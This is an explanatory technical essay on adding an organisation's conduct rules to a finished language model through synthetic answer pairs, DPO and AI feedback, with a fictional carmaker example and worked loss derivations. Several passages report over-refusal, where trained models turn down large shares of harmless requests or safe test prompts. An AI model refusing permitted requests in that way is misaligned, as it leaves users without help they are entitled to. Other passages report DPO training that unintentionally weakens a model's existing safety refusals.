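# Training a Company's Conduct Rules into a Finished Language Model: Synthetic Answer Pairs, DPO and AI Feedback

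## Adding an organisation's rules to a finished model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training on a vast body of writing teaches it to continue a document, but not to answer questions reliably. Developers therefore train it again on requests paired with good answers. The resulting instruction-tuned model follows requests and usually refuses some harmful ones. Training that shapes what a model will and will not do is called alignment.

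Many companies and public bodies that build assistants on instruction-tuned models have conduct rules that the models' developers did not anticipate. For example, a bank may not want its assistant to give investment advice, and a carmaker may not want its assistant to discuss competitors. One way to make a model follow such rules is a second alignment stage, in which the organisation trains the finished model further on examples made from its own rules. Another language model usually writes most of these examples.

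Here, "policy" always means the organisation's written rules. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), it means the model itself, which chooses an action in each situation. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses both meanings in one sentence, in which a "policy model" writes responses to a query, an image and "the policy".

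### Universal harms and house rules

A model's first alignment targets harms that almost any operator would want to prevent. *Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024), an IBM proposal for training a company's conduct guidelines into a model, lists hate, malice, exclusion, profanity and toxicity. Test sets for these harms already exist, and a refusal that suits one operator mostly suits others.

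An organisation-specific rule forbids something that is harmless elsewhere. A carmaker's assistant may have to decline to say which of two cars brakes better, though a motoring magazine's assistant ought to answer. A model cannot work out from general good sense which of the two it is working for, or what that employer has decided. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of an airline that forbids its assistant to discuss the weather. A passenger might take a forecast as official word on a delay, which would explain a rule that otherwise looks odd.

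An organisation's rules can also be looser than the provider's defaults. Achintalwar and colleagues mention a complaints desk, where the assistant must keep working through abusive messages, and a medical application, where the names of body parts are not profanity. Ready-made training data seldom cover such cases. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, another IBM project, report that a public dataset on handling questions about competitors is hard to find, if one exists.

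Model providers leave room for this layer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, from highest to lowest: root rules, OpenAI's rules for particular products, the instructions of the business that builds on the model, and users' requests. Nobody can override the root rules, which are mostly prohibitions on contributing to catastrophe, physical harm or lawbreaking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for deferring to others: a model that obeyed only what OpenAI thought good for society would make OpenAI the judge of morality for everyone. Askell and Carlsmith compare a business that builds on a model to an employer who takes on staff from an agency, where the agency's norms of conduct come first.

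That order is fairly secure while the business only gives the model instructions, but less so once the business trains it, because the new training changes the same weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) that the provider's safety training changed. Baracaldo and colleagues list the loss of earlier alignment through later fine-tuning as a known problem that calls for extra protection.

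### The carmaker's assistant

The example throughout is a fictional carmaker, AutoVia Motors. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for organisations' own rules, includes a long policy for AutoVia, but only two of its rules are needed here. The assistant may give published safety ratings for AutoVia's cars, but it must not compare those cars with competitors' cars.

Suppose a customer writes: "Is your Vertex safer than the Corvane Trail? We have two small children." (Both cars are invented, and so are their ratings.)

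A compliant answer would be: "I can't compare our cars with other manufacturers' models, but the Vertex has a five-star overall crash rating from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. You can look up any car you are considering in NHTSA's online ratings."

A violating answer would be: "The Vertex is the safer choice. Both cars have five stars overall, but the Trail did worse in the side-impact test, which is the most relevant test when children ride in the back."

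The question and its two answers make an answer pair. The compliant answer is labelled "chosen" and the violating one "rejected". The violating answer is polite, relevant and possibly true, so it would not match anything on the provider's list of harms. The compliant answer gives the part of the information that the policy allows, rather than only refusing.

Another customer might write, "I've ruled out every other brand. Between your Vertex and your Summit, which has the better crash rating?" The policy allows this question, even though the customer mentions other brands and asks which car is better, because AutoVia makes both cars and the ratings are public. A test question this close to a rule's boundary is called an edge query. Some edge queries fall on the forbidden side, such as "What will I miss about my Trail if I switch to a Vertex?", which invites a comparison without asking for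 one.

An assistant over-refuses when it declines a request that the policy allows, as it would by turning away the Vertex-or-Summit customer. Safety research usually defines the term more narrowly. *Suan* (2026), for example, measures the percentage of benign instructions that a model wrongly rejects. "Benign" is too broad a standard for a company, because the question about the Trail is benign and the assistant should still decline the comparison.

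### Prompt, filter or weights

AutoVia could put its competitor rule in any of three places, or in several at once.

The simplest method is the system prompt, a text that the operator places before every conversation. The company can read it and change a rule by editing a line. Customers often cannot read it, and OpenAI notes that users may not even know such instructions exist. The model has to process the whole text again with each request. Companies keep their prompts private, but Wang and colleagues estimate that the policies of commercial assistants run from about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 50 to 200 for a typical user's query. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the policy's share at roughly 35% of input tokens even in τ-Bench, a simplified simulation of customer service.

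The complexity of the rules matters as well as their length. Liu and colleagues also generated artificial rulebooks, varying how many tasks each contained and how deeply its if-then conditions were nested. With the rules in the prompt, the open model Qwen-3-32B completed 83% of tasks under the easiest rulebooks and 11% under the hardest. The models date from 2025 and the tasks involved using tools correctly rather than avoiding a topic, so the results are weak evidence about how well a model would follow a two-line policy. But they suggest why a company with hundreds of interlocking rules might consider methods other than prompting.

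A filter is a separate model that reads the customer's question, the assistant's answer or both, and blocks what breaks the rules. Older filters recognise a fixed list of harms. Newer ones, such as *DynaGuard* (2025) and *AdaGuard* (2026), take the operator's own rules as text at run time, so changing a rule requires no retraining. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading general models and five configurable filter models on applying a written policy, and found them far from reliable, especially where one rule depended on another or the policy defined new concepts.

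*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the delay and error rates of a filter used at Uber. Each check takes a median of 95 milliseconds, and the customer waits for two, one on the question and one on the answer. On the team's test set, the best configuration let through 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked and blocked about 3.6% of legitimate ones. A smaller model took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49 to 67% of legitimate requests. Somebody also has to update the list of permitted requests as the product changes.

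In return, the rules stay readable, and the operator can log each decision to block. However, a filter cannot write the better answer. If it blocked the rule-breaking reply about the Trail, the customer would get a stock message instead of the Vertex's rating.

The last option is to train the rules into the model's weights, in the second alignment stage. Most of the expense comes before release, in data, computing and tests. The organisation also needs a model whose weights it can train, which is why Achintalwar and colleagues hold that developers can align a model further only if it is open. Training then lets the organisation shorten the prompt, by up to 97.3% in the artificial rulebooks of Liu and colleagues. But their ordinary fine-tuning needed a great deal of data, and its success rate fell by up to 46% as the rules' conditions became more deeply nested.

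*SIRF* (2026) describes a more cautious trial on a model for industrial content moderation. After training the model on the rules, its developers shortened the prompt by only 13% and kept every rule. Median response time fell by 9 to 18%, depending on load. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the score at the strictest setting dropped from 71.3 to 66.9. Rewording alone caused that drop, which is a reason to doubt that trained-in rules can simply replace written ones.

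The biggest disadvantage of training rules into a model's weights is that they are hard to inspect. A company can't directly read what the model has learned about competitors, so it has to ask many questions and infer the rule from the answers. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) argues for staying with prompts for this reason. In its method, a model reads about 20 answer pairs and writes the principles behind them as a system prompt. On specialised datasets, these prompts often beat DPO, a training method explained below, even though DPO had about 1,000 pairs to learn from. On a dataset of general helpfulness, DPO did better, scoring 0.70 against 0.55 for the prompt, which was barely above chance. The paper's explanation is that some preferences can't be reduced to a short set of rules.

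This weakens the case for the second stage, because a company's policy is already a set of written rules, which a prompt conveys well. If AutoVia has two rules and a capable model, it should probably put them in the prompt and skip the training. The case for training depends on policies that are too long to send with every request, or on rules that the model still breaks when they are in the prompt.

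### From policy document to release

The work starts with a policy document. In the format of Baracaldo and colleagues, each entry names a risk, lists what a reply may and cannot contain, and belongs to a policy file with a version number. People have to review the drafts. IBM gave 102 draft policies to five reviewers, including legal and security experts, and one approver with real authority. They kept 80, and many of the others duplicated or overlapped one another. AutoVia's reviewers would have to decide, for instance, whether the assistant may even name a competitor.

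Next, a language model writes questions for each rule. These should include both clear-cut and borderline requests, some allowed and some forbidden. Each question then needs one answer that follows the rules and one that breaks them. The compliant answer often comes from a model with the policy in its prompt. Realistic violating answers are harder to get, and *SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) produces them by having one model provoke another into breaking the rules.

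Three methods of training recur in the literature:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, and so uses only the compliant half of each pair.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both halves. It raises the probability of the compliant answer relative to the violating one, measured against a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training.
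- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) needs no fixed pairs. The model writes its own answers, another model scores them against the written rules, and training favours what scored well. Here too a reference model limits how far training can move. The precursor is Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022.

The content of the training data matters at least as much as the choice of method. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) describes five models trained only on refusals. Three of them were refusing more than 80% of harmless requests within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30. Mixing in helpful answers corrected much of this, and the selected versions refused about 90 to 93% of harmful prompts and 14 to 23% of harmless ones. An AutoVia model trained only on refusals about the Trail could likewise be expected to start refusing questions about the Vertex.

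Before release, the company tests the model on questions that it kept out of training. There may be thousands of answers to mark, so the marker is usually an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether each answer complies with the policy. Many teams, including Wang, Huang and colleagues, test for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look unsafe, with unsafe counterparts. XSTest is useful for checking the provider's layer, but it contains nothing about AutoVia. The company also needs its own edge queries, because a model could do well on XSTest and still turn away everyone who asks about crash ratings.

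A model that passes testing can still diverge from the policy later, which is called policy drift. It takes three forms. Drift can happen within a long conversation, as when a customer keeps bringing up the Trail and the assistant is making comparisons by the fortieth message. It can also follow further training, as when AutoVia teaches the model to book service appointments and finds that this has unintentionally weakened the competitor rule. Finally, the policy can change while the model stays the same. Suppose AutoVia's lawyers decide next spring that the assistant may mention competitors' recalls. A system prompt can be updated with one new line, but a model trained on the old rule will keep refusing until someone makes new pairs and trains it again, or finds an instruction strong enough to override what it learned.

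## Theory: what DPO changes in a finished model

DPO trains a model directly on answer pairs, with no separate model to score the answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers first train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to score highly without moving too far from its starting point, called the reference model. Formally, the objective is to maximise the reward minus β times the distance from the reference model. RLAIF starts from the same objective. DPO turns this objective into a formula that needs only the probabilities of two answers, which is also the source of its main weakness.

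### From the objective to the loss

The derivation uses these symbols:

- x is a question and y is any possible answer to it. In an answer pair, c is the compliant answer and v the violating one.
- p(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to question x.
- q(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model.
- r(x,y) is the reward, a number that is higher the better y follows the policy.
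- β (beta) is a positive number that the developer chooses. The higher it is, the more it costs to move away from the reference model.

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log[p(y|x) / q(y|x)] over the answers that the model in training would give. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. (All logarithms here are natural.) For one question, then, training should maximise the average over those answers of

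r(x,y) − β log[p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales the result:

p*(y|x) = q(y|x) exp[r(x,y) / β] / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of q(y|x) exp[r(x,y) / β] over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. No model does better than p* because the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the distance between p and p*. The first term does not depend on p, and the distance is smallest, at zero, when p equals p*.

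Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. DPO avoids the problem by expressing the reward in terms of the best model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log[p*(y|x) / q(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The next ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers c to v as σ[r(x,c) − r(x,v)], where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) turns any number into a probability. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it disappears in the subtraction. Putting the model in training, p, in the place of p* leaves the margin:

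m = β { log[p(c|x) / q(c|x)] − log[p(v|x) / q(v|x)] }

Training then looks for the p that makes the recorded preferences most probable, which means minimising the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = −log σ(m)

Each training step pushes the probability of the compliant answer up and that of the violating one down, with a strength proportional to σ(−m). The push is strongest on the pairs the model gets most wrong, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. As the margin grows, the push weakens but never reaches zero. If human judges preferred the compliant answer seven times out of ten, a finite margin would fit the data best. Under a company's policy, the compliant answer is always the preferred one, so a wider margin always lowers the loss.

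### An aligned model as the reference

In the original recipe, the reference model has had only SFT, but in a second alignment stage it is a finished model that already has its provider's safety training. Under the formula for p*, if two answers earn the same reward, the best model keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model. Rewarding only the company's competitor rule should therefore leave the model's refusals of dangerous requests unchanged.

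At the start of training p equals q, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. This is true even for a question that the finished model already answers correctly every time, so DPO will keep changing the model on such pairs.

The loss also measures how much the model's preference between the two answers has changed, not which answer it now prefers. Suppose the finished model is 10,000 times as likely to give the violating answer about the Trail as the compliant one. With β at 0.1, a margin of 0.7 means the odds have shifted towards the compliant answer by a factor of e^7, about 1,100. The pair would look well learned, but the model would still favour the violating answer by about nine to one. Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO can fail to correct a model's rankings, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

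It also matters who wrote the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues assume that both answers come from the reference model. When the answers come from another source, as in most synthetic pairs, they recommend first running SFT on the chosen answers and using the resulting model as the reference. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the source of the answers but doesn't remove it.

### The loss on one pair

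The table shows changes in log-probability for the question about the Vertex and the Trail, again with β at 0.1. The changes are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

| Outcome | Compliant answer | Violating answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Compliant answer rises | +2 nats | −5 nats | 0.7 | 0.40 |
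| Both answers fall | −4 nats | −15 nats | 1.1 | 0.29 |

Training has worked as intended when the compliant answer becomes more likely. In this case its log-probability rises by 2, making it about seven times as likely, while the violating answer's falls by 5, making it about 150 times less likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7, which gives a loss of about 0.40.

When both answers become less likely, the margin is 0.1 × (−4 + 15) = 1.1 and the loss is about 0.29. This outcome is better by DPO's measure, even though the compliant answer has become about 55 times less likely. The loss depends on the gap between the two answers' changes in log-probability, not on how likely the compliant answer is.

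Real training runs can produce much larger falls in probability. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained the small open model Pythia-410M on a public dataset of human preferences. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell by 26.35 nats on average, and that of the chosen answers fell by 11.9, making the chosen answers roughly 150,000 times less likely. The outputs that were already most likely gained 5.85 nats.

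Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give a mathematical reason. The objective above penalises the model's distance from the reference over all possible answers. They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from another objective, which penalises distance only on answers that appear in the data, normally two per question. Under that objective, the best solution cuts both answers to at most 1/e (about 37%) of their former probability, provided that some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. This is nearly always the case, because there are so many possible answers. A developer who minimises the DPO loss cannot specify which of the two objectives the model should satisfy.

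### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities add up to one, so when both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss improves while the chosen answers become less likely on average. This is often harmless, because any exact wording of AutoVia's reply is improbable anyway, and the company loses nothing if a good paraphrase takes its place. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

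Razin and colleagues produced both kinds with one-word answers. They trained each model with DPO on a single question, which asked whether it agreed with a statement. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

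This happens because of how a model chooses words. It stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each word, and it scores a word by how well that vector matches the model's internal state at that point in the text. DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two vectors are alike, the subtraction cancels what they have in common. In an invented example, the first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for brevity. The chosen word "No" is (−1, 1), the rejected word "Never" is (−1.2, 0), and "Yes" is (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (0.2, 1), which no longer points toward disagreement. A step in that direction adds 0.8 to the score of "No" and 1.2 to the score of "Yes".

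With longer answers, displacement also depends on how similar the model's internal states are while it reads each answer. Razin and colleagues measure this with the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). It sums the internal states over each answer, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. Pairs with high scores are more likely to cause displacement. In tests on 512-pair subsets of UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, subsets with higher scores always showed worse displacement. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, barely predicted it. A reviewer therefore can't find the risky pairs by looking for shared wording, which complicates the use of closely matched pairs such as SpecAlign's.

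One of the paper's experiments resembles a company's second stage. It trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, only to refuse more unsafe requests. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, the researchers sampled two answers from the model and ranked refusals above non-refusals. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of cases both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on held-out requests. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drops.

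When the researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rates instead. The rates also rose when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but fell again when they kept more. The riskiest pairs tended to contain two refusals or two non-refusals. AutoVia should therefore be wary of pairs in which both answers decline the comparison and differ only in politeness.

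The models are small and date from 2024, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always does this. In the same experiment, pairs of human-labelled answers from a variety of models caused no displacement. Still, the result shows that a company can make a model less likely to follow a rule by training it on examples that all follow the rule.

DPO can also make answers worse without making them unsafe. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes models trained to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. After SFT and then DPO, they refused every harmful test prompt and only 11% of harmless ones, but 94 to 95% of the refusals were of low quality, much like those of the untrained model. After SFT alone, 32 to 45% were of medium or high quality. The paper attributes this to the DPO loss, which compares two answers and does not reward fluent Hausa.

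Other research broadly supports the link with similar pairs, although *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that each research group measures similarity differently. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a few outlier tokens account for most of the shift in probability. Several earlier studies found that DPO harms mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct, so the probability a correct answer loses seldom goes to another correct one. A company rule that requires exact wording, such as a legal notice, may be vulnerable for the same reason.

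### Remedies and how well they work

The most common remedy adds an SFT term to the loss:

L = −log σ(m) − λ log p(c|x)

The number λ sets how much the compliant answer's own probability counts. In the worked example, a λ of only 0.02 is enough for the outcome where the compliant answer's probability rises to score better than the one where both answers' probabilities fall. In actual training, *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that a low λ may leave the problem unsolved, while a λ high enough to solve it makes the SFT term dominate and moves the model far from the reference. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals more.

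Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used a λ of 0.5 on a model with 4 billion parameters, averaging log-probabilities per token. The chosen answers ended about as likely as they began, and at least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely. The SFT term may have kept the chosen answers from becoming less likely, but Yuan did not run a comparison without it.

Mouiche and Bahi compared other remedies on Pythia-410M. Longer SFT before DPO did not help, and the chosen answers still lost 12.2 nats. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever wider one, reduced the drop to about 1 nat. With Cal-DPO, which ties the implied rewards to fixed targets, the chosen answers gained about 1 nat. They gained 1.2 to 1.3 nats with the paper's own method, Gate-DPO, which weakens the downward push on a rejected answer once that answer is already very improbable.

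These results come from one small model, and they don't always agree with other work. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that reducing the weight of the rejected answer largely prevents displacement, but in the Pythia comparison the log-probability of the chosen answers still fell by 10.6 nats under that method. Razin and colleagues also saw displacement with IPO in their one-word tests. Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a measure that is lowest when an answer keeps its original probability. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, they report competitive results and less displacement than with DPO.

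A remedy usually reduces the margin, and *DPO-Shift* proves that its own method must. Gate-DPO ended with a margin of 8.5 to 8.9 nats between chosen and rejected answers, compared with 14.45 for plain DPO. A team that watched only the margin would therefore have picked plain DPO, the worse model. Logging the probability of the chosen answers too takes almost no extra work, because the loss already requires it.

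### SafeDPO

People often find a rule-breaking answer more helpful than a compliant one, so ordinary preference data can contradict a policy. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, deal with this by using two kinds of label: which answer is more helpful, and whether each one is safe. Before training, SafeDPO rearranges the pairs as follows:

- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
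- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap places.
- If both answers are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

An AutoVia customer might well prefer the reply that calls the Vertex the safer choice. If "safe" means "compliant", SafeDPO labels that reply as rejected. When both replies are compliant, it labels the more helpful one as preferred.

The rule follows from the DPO derivation if every unsafe answer has a reward of minus infinity. The factor exp[r(x,y) / β] is then zero, so the best model never gives an unsafe answer. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one with probability 1, which justifies the swap.

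SafeDPO adds one parameter, Δ (delta), to DPO. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, the loss becomes −log σ(m − Δ). The main experiments set β to 0.1 and Δ to 10. At the margin of 0.7 from the worked example, plain DPO pushes at about a third of full strength, while SafeDPO pushes at over 99.9%. The push eases only as the margin nears 10, which at this β means a gap of 100 nats between the answers.

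Kim and colleagues prove that Δ does not change the optimal solution. But that solution gives unsafe answers a probability of exactly zero, which no finite amount of training reaches, so the proof is of little use for predicting the model a company would get. In practice, a Δ of 50 made the model less helpful, and they recommend values from 0 to 10.

On PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of mostly risky questions, an automatic safety scorer rated 97% of SafeDPO's answers harmless, and GPT-4 rated all of them harmless. Plain DPO, trained on the dataset's harmlessness labels, got 77% from the same scorer. Human raters called 94% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 50% helpful, compared with 43% and 87% for the model before this training. Some loss of helpfulness is intended, since the raters counted assistance with harmful requests as helpful.

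On XSTest, SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the safe prompts, while the other methods refused between 0 and 4%. However, all its answers to the unsafe prompts were harmless, compared with 86% for the best alternative. Kim and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to the hard constraint, which they say makes the model cautious about safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

Two things limit what a company can conclude from these figures. The starting model gave unsafe answers more than half the time, so the experiments show that SafeDPO can make a fairly unsafe model safe, but they don't test adding a rule to a model that already behaves well. The result also didn't carry over to another research group's tests. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) used SafeDPO as a baseline with a different starting model and different safety data. In its main comparison, 45 to 47%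 of SafeDPO's answers were harmless, with a spread of 20 to 30 points, against 96% for the paper's own method. Researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as its inventors do, but a gap that large suggests that SafeDPO depends heavily on its set-up.

An infinite penalty also suits some rules, such as a ban on instructions for building weapons, better than others. For AutoVia, a stray remark about the Trail probably does less damage than turning away one in eight customers with legitimate questions.

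### Questions outside the pairs

The formula for the best model treats each question separately, so in theory learning not to compare the Vertex with the Trail has no effect on any other question. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so each training step affects its answers to other questions too, and the derivation does not describe how. From the Trail pair, a model could learn to avoid comparisons with competitors, to avoid comparing cars at all, or just to begin with "I can't". All of these would lower the loss on that pair, but only the first would leave the model able to help the customer who is choosing between a Vertex and a Summit.

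The reference model does not determine how training changes answers to prompts outside the pairs, because the loss uses it only to measure the probabilities of the answers in the pairs. If training changes how the assistant responds to a request for dangerous advice, and no pair contains such a request, the change does not affect the loss.

The theory of displacement has similar limits. Razin and colleagues analyse the immediate effect of a training step, and they treat the model's internal states as variables that can change freely rather than as the output of a network. They show that training on pairs about one question can make the compliant answer to another less likely, even when the two do not conflict. But they find it hard to characterise which answers become more likely, except in simple cases. Rafailov and colleagues also left open how DPO generalises to unfamiliar questions.

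DPO can affect tasks outside its training pairs unevenly, as Yuan's experiment shows. Yuan used the pairs to train Qwen3.5-4B to write detailed answers about company filings and to choose the right software tool. The experiment repeated the training eight times to allow for chance, and tested the model on two tasks that appeared in no pair. Accuracy at extracting a few details from a filing fell only from 97.5% to 97.0%, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. Midway through training, the model was giving categories that were not among the five.

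Yuan suspects that the long answers in the pairs interfered with a task that calls for a single label. Performance on the extraction task may have held up because the task involved many of the same companies and sections as the pairs. Both explanations are only plausible guesses, because the study included just three tasks. It also did not test refusals. But if AutoVia's assistant also sorts incoming messages for the service desk, the company should test that task after training, even though no pair mentions it.

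## Training experiments: pairs written from a company's conduct guidelines

The theory of DPO starts from existing answer pairs. A company has to make them first, usually from a document it wrote for people to read. IBM researchers tried this in 2024 with IBM's Business Conduct Guidelines, which cover how employees should handle matters such as confidential information, conflicts of interest and harassment. The public document is 46 pages long, or about 11,500 words.

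### Alignment Studio

Achintalwar and colleagues envisioned an assistant for IBM staff that would answer questions on any topic while following the guidelines. Their design has three components. Framers turn the guidelines into training data, Instructors train the model on those data, and Auditors test the result. A team that wants to write tests first can start with Auditors.

The simplest way to train a model on a document is to have it predict the text word by word, as in its original training. Achintalwar and colleagues argue that this would teach the model the guidelines' vocabulary and general patterns, but not how to apply a policy or judge whether someone has complied with it. An employee usually describes a situation without knowing which of the guidelines' rules applies.

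Framers therefore produce examples of the task itself. The team counted 306 enforceable policies in the guidelines and took three kinds of seed example from the document: topics with their paragraphs, questions with their printed answers, and call-out boxes that describe a situation. These cover only two tasks, summarising and answering questions, so the team used large models such as Llama2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B to generate more. The models generated 100,000 examples, of which about 76,000 remained for training after the team removed malformed ones and set some aside for testing.

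A second dataset consists of scenarios. People wrote the first few by hand, and language models then produced more for every policy. Some scenarios comply with a policy, some violate it, and some are ambiguous because they lack the information needed to decide. In one compliant scenario, a friend asks an employee named Asha about a confidential deal, and she politely declines to answer.

Some rules depend on facts outside the document. A model cannot apply a ban on working for competitors without information about who the competitors are. Achintalwar and colleagues propose taking such facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. AutoVia would have the same problem, because a model with no information about Corvane can't identify the Trail as a competitor's car.

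The demonstration was more limited than the design. The team trained an IBM Granite model with SFT on the instruction examples and gave both the trained and untrained models access to passages from the guidelines. When asked what insider information about an IBM venture fund an employee could send to a brother with an AI start-up, the untrained model explained what insider information is, while the trained model answered "None" and gave the rule. Asked what to be careful about when dividing time between IBM and volunteer work on open-source software, the trained model said only to consult and follow IBM's Open Source Participation Guidelines. Achintalwar and colleagues consider this the better answer, though an employee might have wanted to know what those guidelines require.

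They publish no count of how often either model complied, but they explain how to interpret side-by-side tests. If both models comply, the question was easy enough that the model didn't need the training. If the untrained model does better, the training data may be poor or may contain conflicting values.

### From passages to answer pairs

Six of the same researchers then ran a larger experiment. Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, automated every step from the document to the trained model, so nobody had to write or check examples. They applied the method to the guidelines and, separately, to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

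A parsing tool split the guidelines into 78 chunks. A larger model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, acted as the teacher and wrote two datasets from them. The model being trained was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned.

For the SFT data, the teacher read a chunk and wrote questions about situations that would test the policies in it. It then answered each question, under an instruction to use only the chunk and no prior knowledge. The team allowed some randomness in the questions for variety, but had the teacher always pick the most likely next word in the answers to keep them close to the text.

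The answer pairs came from a different procedure:

1. The teacher judges whether a chunk contains any values or policies, and the system drops chunks that don't.
2. The teacher writes a question about a situation that the chunk covers.
3. It writes an answer that is faithful to the chunk, which becomes the chosen answer.
4. It writes an answer that contradicts the chunk, which becomes the rejected answer.

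One prompt covers the last three steps and is limited to five questions at a time, each with both answers. Requesting many more at once produced malformed and invented material.

The guidelines yielded about 123,000 questions with answers for SFT and 164,000 answer pairs for DPO, including the validation and test sets. That is about 14 DPO pairs for every word in the guidelines. The Declaration, split into 38 chunks, yielded 64,000 questions with answers and 76,000 DPO pairs. Padhi and colleagues found it hard to get good, varied pairs even from a strong teacher model, and they consider quality more important than quantity.

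SFT came first, with up to five passes through the data. The resulting model was both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 100 times lower for DPO than for SFT.

### Results

The main measure was a win rate. An LLM judge, Prometheus 2, picked the better of two models' answers to a test question, using a rubric about faithfulness and relevance to the value in question. Each model's score is its average win rate against the four other models, so 0.5 means it won as often as it lost. The score doesn't measure the share of answers that comply with the policy.

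The table also gives BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for how many short word sequences an answer shares with the teacher's answer. "Raw text" is Mistral trained to predict the document word by word. "Retrieval" means the system found the most relevant chunk and put it in the prompt.

| Model | Retrieval | Guidelines: win rate | Guidelines: BLEU | Declaration: win rate | Declaration: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
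| Raw text | Yes | 0.524 ± 0.08 | 26.1 | 0.497 ± 0.05 | 22.9 |
| SFT | Yes | 0.389 ± 0.10 | 32.7 | 0.492 ± 0.09 | 31.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | Yes | 0.390 ± 0.10 | 32.7 | 0.478 ± 0.09 | 31.2 |
| SFT | No | 0.603 ± 0.07 | 36.7 | 0.649 ± 0.06 | 35.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | No | 0.615 ± 0.06 | 38.5 | 0.640 ± 0.07 | 35.7 |

Most of the measured gain came from SFT. Without retrieval, DPO raised the win rate on the guidelines by 0.012 and lowered it on the Declaration by 0.009. Both changes are much smaller than the stated uncertainties. But those uncertainties match the spread of each model's results across its four opponents, so they are not margins of error for the averages.

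The direct comparisons between the two models are more informative. On the guidelines, the DPO model beat the SFT model 53.9% of the time when the judge read its answer first, and 50.1% when the judge read it second. On the Declaration, whichever model's answer the judge read first won more often. DPO therefore added little or nothing by this measure.

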